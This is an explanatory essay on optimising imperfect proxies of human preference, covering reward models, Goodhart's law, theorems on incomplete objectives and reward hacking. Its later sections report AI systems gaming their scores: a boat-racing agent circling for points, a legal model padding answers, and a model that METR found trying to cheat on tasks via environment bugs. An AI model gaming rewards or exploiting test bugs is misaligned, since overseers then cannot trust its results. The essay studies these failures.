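# Optimising imperfect proxies of human preference

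## What does it mean to optimise a proxy for human preference?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something people value but cannot measure directly. Schools use examination marks as a proxy for learning, and employers use years of experience as a proxy for skill. Engineers who train AI systems also use proxies, because a training procedure needs a number to increase and nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a well-cleaned table. This works as long as the number and the thing people value rise together. But searching for high scores can also turn up options that score well for the wrong reason, and a more thorough search finds more of them.

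The *true objective*, U, is what the people concerned value, whether or not anyone can write it down. The *proxy*, V, is the score that a procedure optimises in place of U. Treating U as a single number is an idealisation, since people disagree with one another and often with themselves, but most of the arguments need only the weaker assumption that some options are better than others. V then matters mainly for how it orders the options. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks the options. It is harmless for V to run from 0 to 100 while U runs from 0 to 10, but not for V to put a worse answer above a better one.

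Some proxies are written by hand. A programmer decides in advance what earns points, such as the distance a robot covers, the unit tests a piece of code passes, or a final answer that matches the answer key. Hand-written proxies take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they cover only what the programmer thought of and could express. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that is to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but leaves people dissatisfied. Automatic checkers for mathematics and code have a narrower version of the same problem. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that tests only the final answer gives equal credit to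 a sound derivation and to a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning.

The alternative is to learn the proxy from human judgements, which is useful because people can often recognise a good result that they could neither specify nor demonstrate.

### From comparisons to a score

A *reward model* is a model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Christiano and colleagues collected a modest number of human judgements and trained a reward model to predict the rest. They thought that having a person score every attempt would take far too much human time, because their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

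The proxy is learned from people's comparisons of pairs. In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each lasting one to two seconds, and marked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. With language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt. Comparisons are more practical than marks out of ten because people often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one consistently.

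To get from pairs to a score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Each output has a hidden score r, and the probability that a person prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives A about a 73% chance, a lead of 2 points about 88%, and a lead of 4 points about 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

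The developers know which output the person chose, and they adjust the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices probable. Training minimises a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the model scores A 2 points above B. If the person also chose A, the loss is about 0.13. If the person chose B, it is about 2.13, and training narrows the gap between the scores until, after repeated steps, B scores higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number. Lambert (2025) sets out this architecture in code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

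A single score has no meaning on its own, because adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against interpreting the raw score as an absolute utility. The formula also assumes that raters' mistakes vanish as the difference in quality grows, but real raters occasionally press the wrong button however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a 10% chance that the rater responds at random.

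Christiano and colleagues used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, when they could see no clear way to write a reward for that behaviour by hand. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes in passing that developers train the reward model to predict comparisons and then use it as a target for another system. A model may not be a good target even if it accurately predicts people's judgements on the pairs they compared.

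### How a score changes what a model produces

Optimisation starts from the *original model*, which has not yet been optimised against the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) names two common ways to optimise it.

*Best-of-n* draws n outputs from the model and keeps the one that the proxy V scores highest, without changing the model itself. With n = 1, the result is just the original model's output. With n = 100, the user sees one of a hundred outputs, chosen solely by V.

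In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After many rounds, the model directly produces the kind of output that best-of-n would have to search for. Developers commonly call the full process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which includes instruction training, collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model to them, and optimising against that reward model.

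Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model used for optimisation only needs to rank outputs correctly, even if its numerical values are wrong. This is clearly true for best-of-n, which uses only the top-ranked output. Reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so the differences between scores also matter, and a proxy that overrates one rare kind of answer can do more harm than the rarity of that answer would suggest.

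Both methods move the model's behaviour away from where it began, and researchers need a way to say how far. The standard measure is *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). Write π₀(y) for the probability that the original model gives output y to some prompt, and π(y) for the probability after optimisation. Then

D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times more probable an output has become under the optimised model, averaged over the outputs that model might produce. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the original model gives each of two answers half the time and the optimised model gives the first answer 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. If the optimised model always gives the first answer, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A value of zero means that the two distributions are identical.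 KL divergence measures how much the model has changed, but not whether it has improved.

In practice, training methods also use the KL divergence to limit how far the model moves from a reference model. Wang and colleagues write the common training objective as the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) expresses the same idea as a constraint, maximising the average proxy score while keeping the divergence below some limit K. Lambert wants such a limit because the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective".

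### Three answers and two searches

A small example shows why the thoroughness of the search matters. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers, with these values:

| Answer | True objective U | Proxy V |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 9 |

An *exact optimiser* is a procedure guaranteed to return the option with the highest proxy score. Here it returns C, the worst of the three answers. An *approximate optimiser* examines only some options and may miss the highest-scoring one. If it examines only A and B, it returns A, the best of the three. Both optimisers use the same proxy, and the exact one finds the answer with the higher proxy score. Testing the proxy on A and B alone would not reveal its fault, because the proxy ranks those two correctly.

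Best-of-n is an approximate optimiser with a dial on it. Suppose that the original model gives answer C once in a thousand times and otherwise gives A and B equally often. Simple probability then yields the average result for each n:

| n | Chance that C is among the drafts | Average V of the winner | Average U of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 7.2 | 7.3 |
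| 1,000 | 63% | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy score rises with every row of the table. The true objective rises at first, because choosing A over B is a real improvement, and then collapses. *Overoptimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall. Here it begins after only eight drafts, where the average U peaks at a little over 7.9. The numbers are invented, and the true objective would not fall if the model's bad answers scored badly on the proxy.

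Nobody can fill in the last column outside an invented example. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats the function that encodes human preferences as "never observed". To measure the harm, experimenters use a *gold reward model*, which stands in for the true objective. They optimise a separate proxy and score the outcome with the gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* charted the rise and fall of the gold score in this way.

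How soon the decline comes depends on how common answers like C are. The proxy's error, V − U, is −1 for A, 0 for B and 8 for C. If errors followed a normal distribution, very large ones would be so rare that a search would seldom find them. An error five standard deviations above the average would turn up about once in 3.5 million draws. *Heavy-tailed error* is proxy error whose extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Under one standard heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), an error that many standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 600 draws, often enough for an ordinary search to find one.

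The natural response to a faulty proxy is to use a *corrective term*, which is anything added to or subtracted from the proxy score to offset a known or suspected fault. A developer who notices that a reward model favours long answers might subtract a little for each extra word. The KL penalty is a corrective term that targets unfamiliar outputs in general. In the three-answer example, subtracting 3 points from C is enough to return A to first place, but this correction was easy to find only because the example included the U column.

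### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money people and firms would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and the relationship looked stable. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this finding as one argument for scrapping direct controls on lending, because if the demand for money was predictable, interest rates alone could control its growth. The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and the broad money supply grew far faster than the equation predicted, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of its estimation. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime, which made banks compete so fiercely for deposits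 that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing their loans. He also noticed that in most developed countries the equation that failed worst was nearly always the one for the central bank's preferred measure of money.

Goodhart's law, in Goodhart's later wording, is that a statistical regularity will collapse when a government tries to rely on it for purposes of control. He first made the point as a joke, in what he calls "a jocular footnote", in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference and published the papers in 1976, lists that paper in a bibliography as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

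The version of Goodhart's law most people know is broader and came from outside economics. Hoskin, in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, wrote that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" as soon as people turn it into a target. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart’s Law*, and many others now quote her sentence.

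The slogan is broader than Goodhart's original observation and groups together different kinds of failure. In Goodhart's case, the relationship failed because people changed their behaviour once the rules changed. Nobody changes their behaviour in the three-answer example. Answer C had a high score and a low value from the start, and only the number of drafts searched changed. Later theorists distinguish four kinds of failure under the one name. We also can't tell from the slogan how much harm to expect, or how soon. In the example, the bad proxy was well worth using for searches of up to ten drafts.

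The law leaves three questions open. The first is what people lose when a proxy leaves out part of what they value, and whether they can lose nearly everything through a small omission. The second is why unusual cases matter so much once a search begins, even though they hardly affect a proxy's average accuracy. The third is whether corrections work when the people making them cannot see U.

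## Why can maximising an incomplete objective destroy what it leaves out?

An objective can be incomplete even if it is right about everything it includes. A website's owners do want clicks, for example, and a department does want publications. People usually leave things out because they are hard to measure or because nobody thought of them, even though they matter. A system gains nothing directly from damaging omitted things such as friendship or clean air, but it can still damage them whenever doing so frees up something it can use to raise its score.

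### A model with a fixed budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model this worry mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. The true objective U is a continuous function that rises with every attribute. People write a proxy V that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those J.

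Every state also has a cost, which rises with every attribute, and only states whose cost is within a fixed budget are possible. Reducing any attribute therefore frees some of the budget. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The optimiser starts from the current state and moves through possible states, by a route the model doesn't specify, until V is as high as it can go.

Theorem 1 is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. Suppose instead that some omitted attribute, say community well-being, were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some resources, which the optimiser could use to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. V does not depend on well-being, so the cut would leave V unchanged and the increase would raise it. The supposed final state therefore did not have the highest possible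 V, so the process had not settled.

The argument holds however much people value well-being and however many attributes the proxy includes. Maximising a proxy that includes 99 of 100 attributes still drives the last one to its minimum. But the argument does depend on the assumption that every reduction frees something useful. A navigation program that minimises driving time gains nothing by making its map ugly, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will.

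The theorem also does not show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it "may not even be suboptimal". The minimum level of what was left out might still be comfortable, or the gains elsewhere might be worth the loss.

### A recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender system, a program that chooses which videos or posts people see. Its designers value advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and U = A + B + C + D. The model represents users' limited attention and the screen's limited space by requiring that A² + B² + C² + D² is at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers optimise V = A + B.

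Suppose that the system starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7, which uses up the whole budget, and that no attribute can go below zero. Suppose also that the optimiser raises A and B together and lowers C and D together. Then the numbers run as follows:

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy V | True objective U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
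| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Because the budget counts squares, each further unit of an attribute uses more of it than the last. At the start, a unit of A uses little of the budget and a unit of C uses a lot, so giving up a little of C allows a rise in A about seven times as large. This ratio falls as A grows. When all four attributes are at 5, the exchange is one for one, and U is at 20, the most the budget allows. Past that point, every gain in revenue takes more from U than it adds. The last step in the table raises V by 0.14 and lowers U by 1.86.

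Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the change in U per unit of budget spent on it. Optimising the proxy raises U while the attributes it mentions are more sensitive than the ones it omits, and lowers U afterwards. V and U rise together at every step up to the third row, so someone who had watched the system only that far would have had good evidence that the proxy worked. V measures A and B perfectly, so the damage comes entirely from the omission.

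Under this budget, maximising a proxy that adds up J of the four attributes gives U = 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. Leaving out one attribute therefore drives it to zero, but U is only 13% below the maximum and still higher than its starting value of 16. The claim that a small omission can destroy nearly everything needs a further argument.

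The starting point also matters. The two-attribute proxy ends at 14.1 wherever it starts, which would be a large improvement for a system that began with all four attributes at 1. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on when proxies fail, gives the example of a nail factory whose mould produces giant, useless nails. Shrinking the mould improves both the number of nails and their size. The essay suggests that most real systems are different because people have already optimised them to some extent. These systems tend to be at points where nobody can improve one thing without making another worse, so increasing the measured value means reducing something else.

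### When the loss has no limit

In the recommender example, the loss stops at 14.1, and would do so even without the floor at zero. Because −1 has the same square as +1, pushing diversity below zero would use up budget instead of releasing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as meeting the conditions of their second theorem, on unlimited loss, but its cost function meets them only while every attribute is zero or more. For U to fall without limit, lowering an omitted attribute must always free resources, however low it already is.

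*Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 paper by the philosopher Neth on the same model, gives an example of this destruction. People value happiness x and beauty y, with U = x + y, but limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The proxy is x alone. At the starting point, x and y are both 3, so U is 6. If beauty cannot fall below zero, the optimiser ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, so U drops to 4.25. If the floor is −10, simple arithmetic gives a final x of 4.32 and a U of about −5.7. If the floor is −100, x is still 4.32 and U is about −95.7. Lowering beauty from 0 to −10 raises happiness by 0.07 points, and lowering it from −10 to −100 adds less than a ten-thousandth of a point. An exact optimiser still makes that trade because it very slightly raises the proxy score.

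Theorem 2 gives the general condition. For a given level u, the acceptable states are those within the budget that have a U of at least u. The set of acceptable states must be *compact* for every u, which means here that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Someone who keeps changing the world in one direction must then eventually run out of budget or reach a state worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any u and any incomplete proxy, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that optimisation ends with U no higher than u. If the condition fails, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

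The proof of the main direction is much like that of Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that V reaches a maximum over the acceptable states. At that maximum, reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed budget to increase one that the proxy includes raises V further. The budget therefore allows a higher V than any acceptable state has, and an optimiser that keeps raising V must eventually leave the acceptable states. The floor has to be low enough for the omitted attribute to be reduced.

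Neth also gives a case where compactness fails. Let the constraint be x + y ≤ 5, let U be x + 2y, and let the proxy be y. Each unit of x that the optimiser gives up allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much to U, and this ratio stays the same however much x is given up. Maximising the proxy therefore also maximises U, even though the proxy omits x, which people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds if some technical conditions are met and the sensitivity of each attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. This is a form of diminishing returns, and it seems a reasonable assumption for most things people value.

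Neth objects that Theorem 2 only covers what would happen if floors were low enough, and actual floors may not be. For example, if beauty's floor is zero and the starting point is x = 2 and y = 2, maximising happiness raises U from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that the theorem's condition excludes any true objective with a limit on how bad things can get, although people can clearly lose by maximising a proxy even when such a limit exists.

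Neth's replacement is a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy drives the attribute to its floor, so it ends in a worse state than doing nothing would. This is probably the more useful result, because people can debate whether the condition holds for a particular attribute without first settling what happens at minus infinity. For example, if a country with no clean water and the best possible amount of everything else would be worse off than it is now, its government should not maximise a score that leaves out clean water.

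Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the recommender example, the condition fails for community well-being because a state with none of it can still reach a U of 17.3, above the starting value of 16. The same calculation shows that the condition fails for diversity. The system still ends below 16 because it loses both. These results all concern the end of the process, so they do not show how soon the decline begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that people should protect the omitted attributes from change or keep revising the proxy.

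### Is one missing value enough?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) had already made a stronger claim informally in *Value is Fragile*. He argued that human value has many dimensions and that losing one of them can make the future worthless. He thought this was true of more than one dimension, but not of all of them. *Complexity of value*, an Alignment Forum entry, gives novelty as an example. A future that kept all our values except novelty might consist of people replaying one optimal experience for ever. The entry compares this to a telephone number, where dialling nine digits out of ten correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

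This argument combines a claim about optimisation with a judgement about value. If the score gives no credit for novelty, any departure from the best experience lowers the score, so a thorough optimiser will remove the variety. Theorem 1 generalises this step. The judgement is that the resulting future has almost no value, however good the repeated experience is. That depends on how values combine, so no theorem about optimisation can establish it.

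In the recommender example, a proxy that omits one of the four attributes keeps 87% of the best possible U when the attributes add up. If they multiply instead, so that U = A × B × C × D, the same proxy still drives the omitted attribute to zero, which makes U zero too. The telephone analogy assumes something like multiplication. Real values are probably a mixture, since many people would regard a world without friendship as ruined but few would say the same of a world without opera. Yudkowsky's claim requires only a few values like friendship, and whoever writes the proxy may not know which ones they are.

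Some readers disputed the claim in the essay's comments. One pointed out that Deep Blue, the chess computer, used an evaluation function with 8,000 parts, and that programmers who lost them all could work them out again from the aim of winning. Another replied that this only works for values that serve some further aim. People don't want friendship or novelty as a means of winning something, so if the objective omits them, there is nothing to reconstruct them from. The reply seems right. A different reader agreed that relentlessly optimising an imprecise objective would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if one agent gained an overwhelming advantage over all others. This reader questioned whether anything will ever optimise that hard, but did not dispute that value is fragile.

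In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) asks when going to an extreme is correct. In his example, a robot can stand on a left-hand or a right-hand square. Only one of them earns reward, and the robot cannot find out which. Suppose it gives the left square a 60% chance. If every turn on the correct square is worth the same as the last, the robot maximises its expected reward by going left and staying there for ever, since walking back and forth only wastes turns. This is the best policy even though it looks like a typical proxy failure, with the 40% chance that the right square is correct counting for nothing.

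According to Armstrong, such behaviour still seems wrong because people's values have diminishing returns. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun would not be ideal. Suppose that n turns on the correct square are worth √n instead of n. Ignoring the walk between squares, a robot with ten turns then does best with about seven on the left and three on the right. Diminishing returns therefore make the robot's behaviour less extreme, provided that its own objective includes them.

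Diminishing returns make matters worse if they are present in what people value but not in the proxy. Suppose the recommender's proxy is still A + B, but U is the sum of the square roots of the four attributes. U starts at 7.3, peaks at 8.9 and ends at 5.3, which is 27% below its starting value, compared with 12% when U was a plain sum. The fall is larger because the first units of diversity and well-being are now the most valuable, and the optimiser removes them along with the rest. Diminishing returns on the listed values also don't protect a value that is missing from the list. A robot that assigns zero probability to people valuing the right-hand square never visits it. Armstrong thinks the complete absence of the ideal objective from the candidates is probably the most important problem to solve.

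Correlated values are a better defence. Armstrong describes "gains from trade", where one course of action serves several objectives at once, and expects proxy failures to be milder where these are common. Suppose that good engagement always produced an equal amount of community well-being, so that D always equalled B. Maximising A + B would then end with U at 16.3 instead of 14.1, though diversity would still go to zero. This benefit lasts only if the optimiser cannot separate engagement from well-being. If the two only happened to go together in the page designs people had tried so far, an optimiser could find a design with one and not the other. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model it always can, because any attribute can fall on its own.

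### Can an incomplete proxy ever be safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues worked out when a proxy can leave things out without ever misleading. They compare *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. A proxy and a true objective are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true one.

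Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which reverses the owner's ranking. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy can also ignore differences in importance, and whether this is safe depends on their size. Giving every room equal points is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but unsafe if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two together. As a rule of thumb, the omitted details must together matter less than any single detail that the proxy includes.

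This safety disappears when the robot can act randomly. Under one policy, the robot cleans only the attic. Under another, it cleans the kitchen and then has a 90% chance of cleaning the attic. If the proxy still counts the attic and the bedroom, the first policy has the higher average proxy score (1 versus 0.9) but the lower average true score (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return on one while lowering it on the other. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, this holds only if one of the functions is constant or both rank every policy identically. If the rankings are identical, the proxy has left out nothing that affects them.

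This can happen because average reward is linear. A policy's score is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, each multiplied by how often the policy is expected to take that action there (usually with less weight on later steps). Each reward function therefore corresponds to an arrow in the space of these frequencies, which points towards higher scores. Unless two arrows point the same way or one has no length, as with a constant reward, some small step raises one score and lowers the other. Such a step is always possible because small changes in a policy's probabilities can move it in any direction in this space.

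Restricting the policies can change the answer. A finite set, such as all the policies that never act at random, has gaps between its policies, so a small step from one may not reach another. Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable proxy then always exists, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. They gradually rotate the true reward's arrow until it is about to reverse the order of some pair of policies. At that point the pair is tied, and a proxy that ties two policies without reversing any is unhackable. But the restrictions an engineer would most naturally try do not help, because small steps in every direction are still possible within the set of all policies that come close to the best proxy score, and within the set of policies that are nearly free of randomness.

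An incomplete proxy does not always lead to disaster. A robot that maximises its points for the attic and the bedroom will clean both, and the worst that can happen is a dirty kitchen. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses a single pair of policies, even a pair that no training process would ever encounter. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while it learns to wash dishes. Such a policy would count as a reversal, but nobody needs to worry about it. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out a proof of safety based on the proxy alone, with no limit on the policies or the amount of optimisation. It does not estimate how likely or how large the harm would be. Estimating that requires looking at what has happened when people optimised real scores.

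### What has happened with hand-written scores

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case, an agent trained on a boat-racing game called Coast Runners. The intended goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible. As DeepMind (2020) explains, the agent also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which was supposed to help it learn the course. This made the best policy to go round in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly, which the agent did. The case resembles the budget model, with playing time as the limited resource, because time spent finishing the race left less time for hitting blocks.

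Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this more systematically. According to Skalse and colleagues, they wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of them. So optimising an incomplete score is not always harmful in practice. The result does not show how often scores in ordinary use lead to reward hacking, because Pan and colleagues built these proxies to study failure.

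They also found that the harm could come suddenly, with the proxy and the true reward rising together for a while before the true reward collapsed and the proxy kept climbing. The recommender example has a gentle peak, so a designer who stopped a little late would lose little, but a sudden collapse gives much less warning. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this happens because training often settles on behaviour that is far from optimal, even by the proxy. When a better method or a longer run escapes from that behaviour, the agent may start doing something entirely different. They cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel, and did so much better than earlier agents that it broke the simulator.

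In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, to answer legal questions. They deliberately chose a bad proxy as a demonstration, scoring answers on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length, with no credit for being right. Before training, the model got 50% of 320 yes-or-no questions right, the same as guessing. Afterwards it got 7.2% right. Most of the new failures were responses that lacked a properly formatted answer. The share of responses that contained one fell from 90% to 10.9%, while the average length rose from 107 words to 193.

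Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, and they prove that a model loses nothing by withholding its answer if the proxy doesn't penalise it. Their training records suggest a simpler explanation. Each response was limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the instructions put the answer on the last line, and the proxy rewarded length beyond what the limit allowed. Responses grew until they reached the limit, which cut off the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet tell this apart from a learned reluctance to commit, and they trained only one model, once. On either reading, the case fits the theory unusually well, because the proxy left out the answer and padding displaced it within a fixed number of tokens.

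The model does not seem to have lost its legal knowledge either. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but this result is based on only about 35 answers and is compatible with guessing. Sahoo and Shenk also designed a warning score to detect responses that look more lawyerly than they are. The score depended almost entirely on length, so it rose close to its maximum during training and could no longer separate good responses from bad ones. A monitor built from the same features as the proxy is likely to fail when the proxy does.

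Exploiting a score can also make a measurement unreliable. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). A task's scoring rules are a hand-written proxy for doing the task, and they can leave out the requirement to do it by legitimate means. METR defines cheating as raising the score through bugs in the test environment or strategies that the task disallows. It detected attempts to cheat at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

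The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the attempts produces such a wide interval because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities from other benchmark results, supplied by OpenAI, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was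 not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

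## Why does optimisation seek out the cases where a proxy fails?

A proxy can mislead people even if it leaves nothing out and its errors average zero, because people choose the option with the highest score. If the proxy score V is the true value U plus an error, choosing the highest V favours options with a high U and also options with a large positive error. The chosen option's error is therefore usually positive, even though the average across all options is zero.

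*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several plans and choose the one with the highest estimate. In its example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three plans are each worth zero. The estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen plan is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

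Real differences between the plans reduce the disappointment, but only slowly. In a correction to their simulation results, Smith and Winkler (2007) report an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the plans' true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. When the values are 1 apart, the decision maker still picks the best plan 73% of the time, even though the estimate for the chosen plan is too high on average. Adding plans increases the disappointment, because the largest error tends to grow with the number of plans. With 100 equally worthless plans the expected disappointment would be 2.5, and with 1,000 it would be 3.2.

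### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds of failure in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The mildest, which they call *regressional*, is selection on random error. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but a team chosen this way will play less well than its height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this kind of failure.

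In *extremal* failure, the highest scores come from conditions in which the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Someone who learned in ordinary weather how its readings relate to damage would then underestimate the damage from the worst storms.

*Causal* failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises them without teaching the pupils anything.

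In *adversarial* failure, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. The standard story is that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, though Manheim and Garrabrant express some doubt about its truth when they tell it.

These kinds of failure often occur together. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of this classification, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional one doesn't resemble what Goodhart's law was originally about. The second objection is historically fair, since the banks Goodhart described changed their behaviour and nobody does so in regressional failure. But regressional and extremal failure matter most for a method like best-of-n, because they need only selection among existing options.

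Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial, so someone who has dealt with the early kinds may not have met the later ones yet. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial failure from its conclusions because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. In 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in its test environments, which suggests that researchers can no longer assume the strongest models are too weak to do this.

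### Ordinary noise

The regressional case can be solved exactly. Let X be an option's true value, so U = X, and let Z be the proxy's error, so V = X + Z. Suppose X and Z are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero.

We want the average true value of the options that score v. Try a guess of the form bV, and choose b so that the leftover, X − bV, has no correlation with V. The covariance of X with V is Var(X), because Z is independent of X. The variance of V is Var(X) + Var(Z). The leftover is therefore uncorrelated with V when

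Var(X) − b(Var(X) + Var(Z)) = 0

which gives b = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). For normal variables like these, being uncorrelated means being independent, so the leftover averages zero whatever the score is. Hence

E[U | V = v] = v × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If values and errors have equal variance, the factor is one half, so an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average and the other 2 points are error. If the errors have three times the variance of the values, the factor falls to one quarter.

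The factor is always positive, so an option with a higher score is worth more on average. Someone who expects an option to be worth its proxy score will be disappointed, and more so at higher scores, but choosing the top option is still the best choice given the available information. A more thorough search is therefore not harmful in this model.

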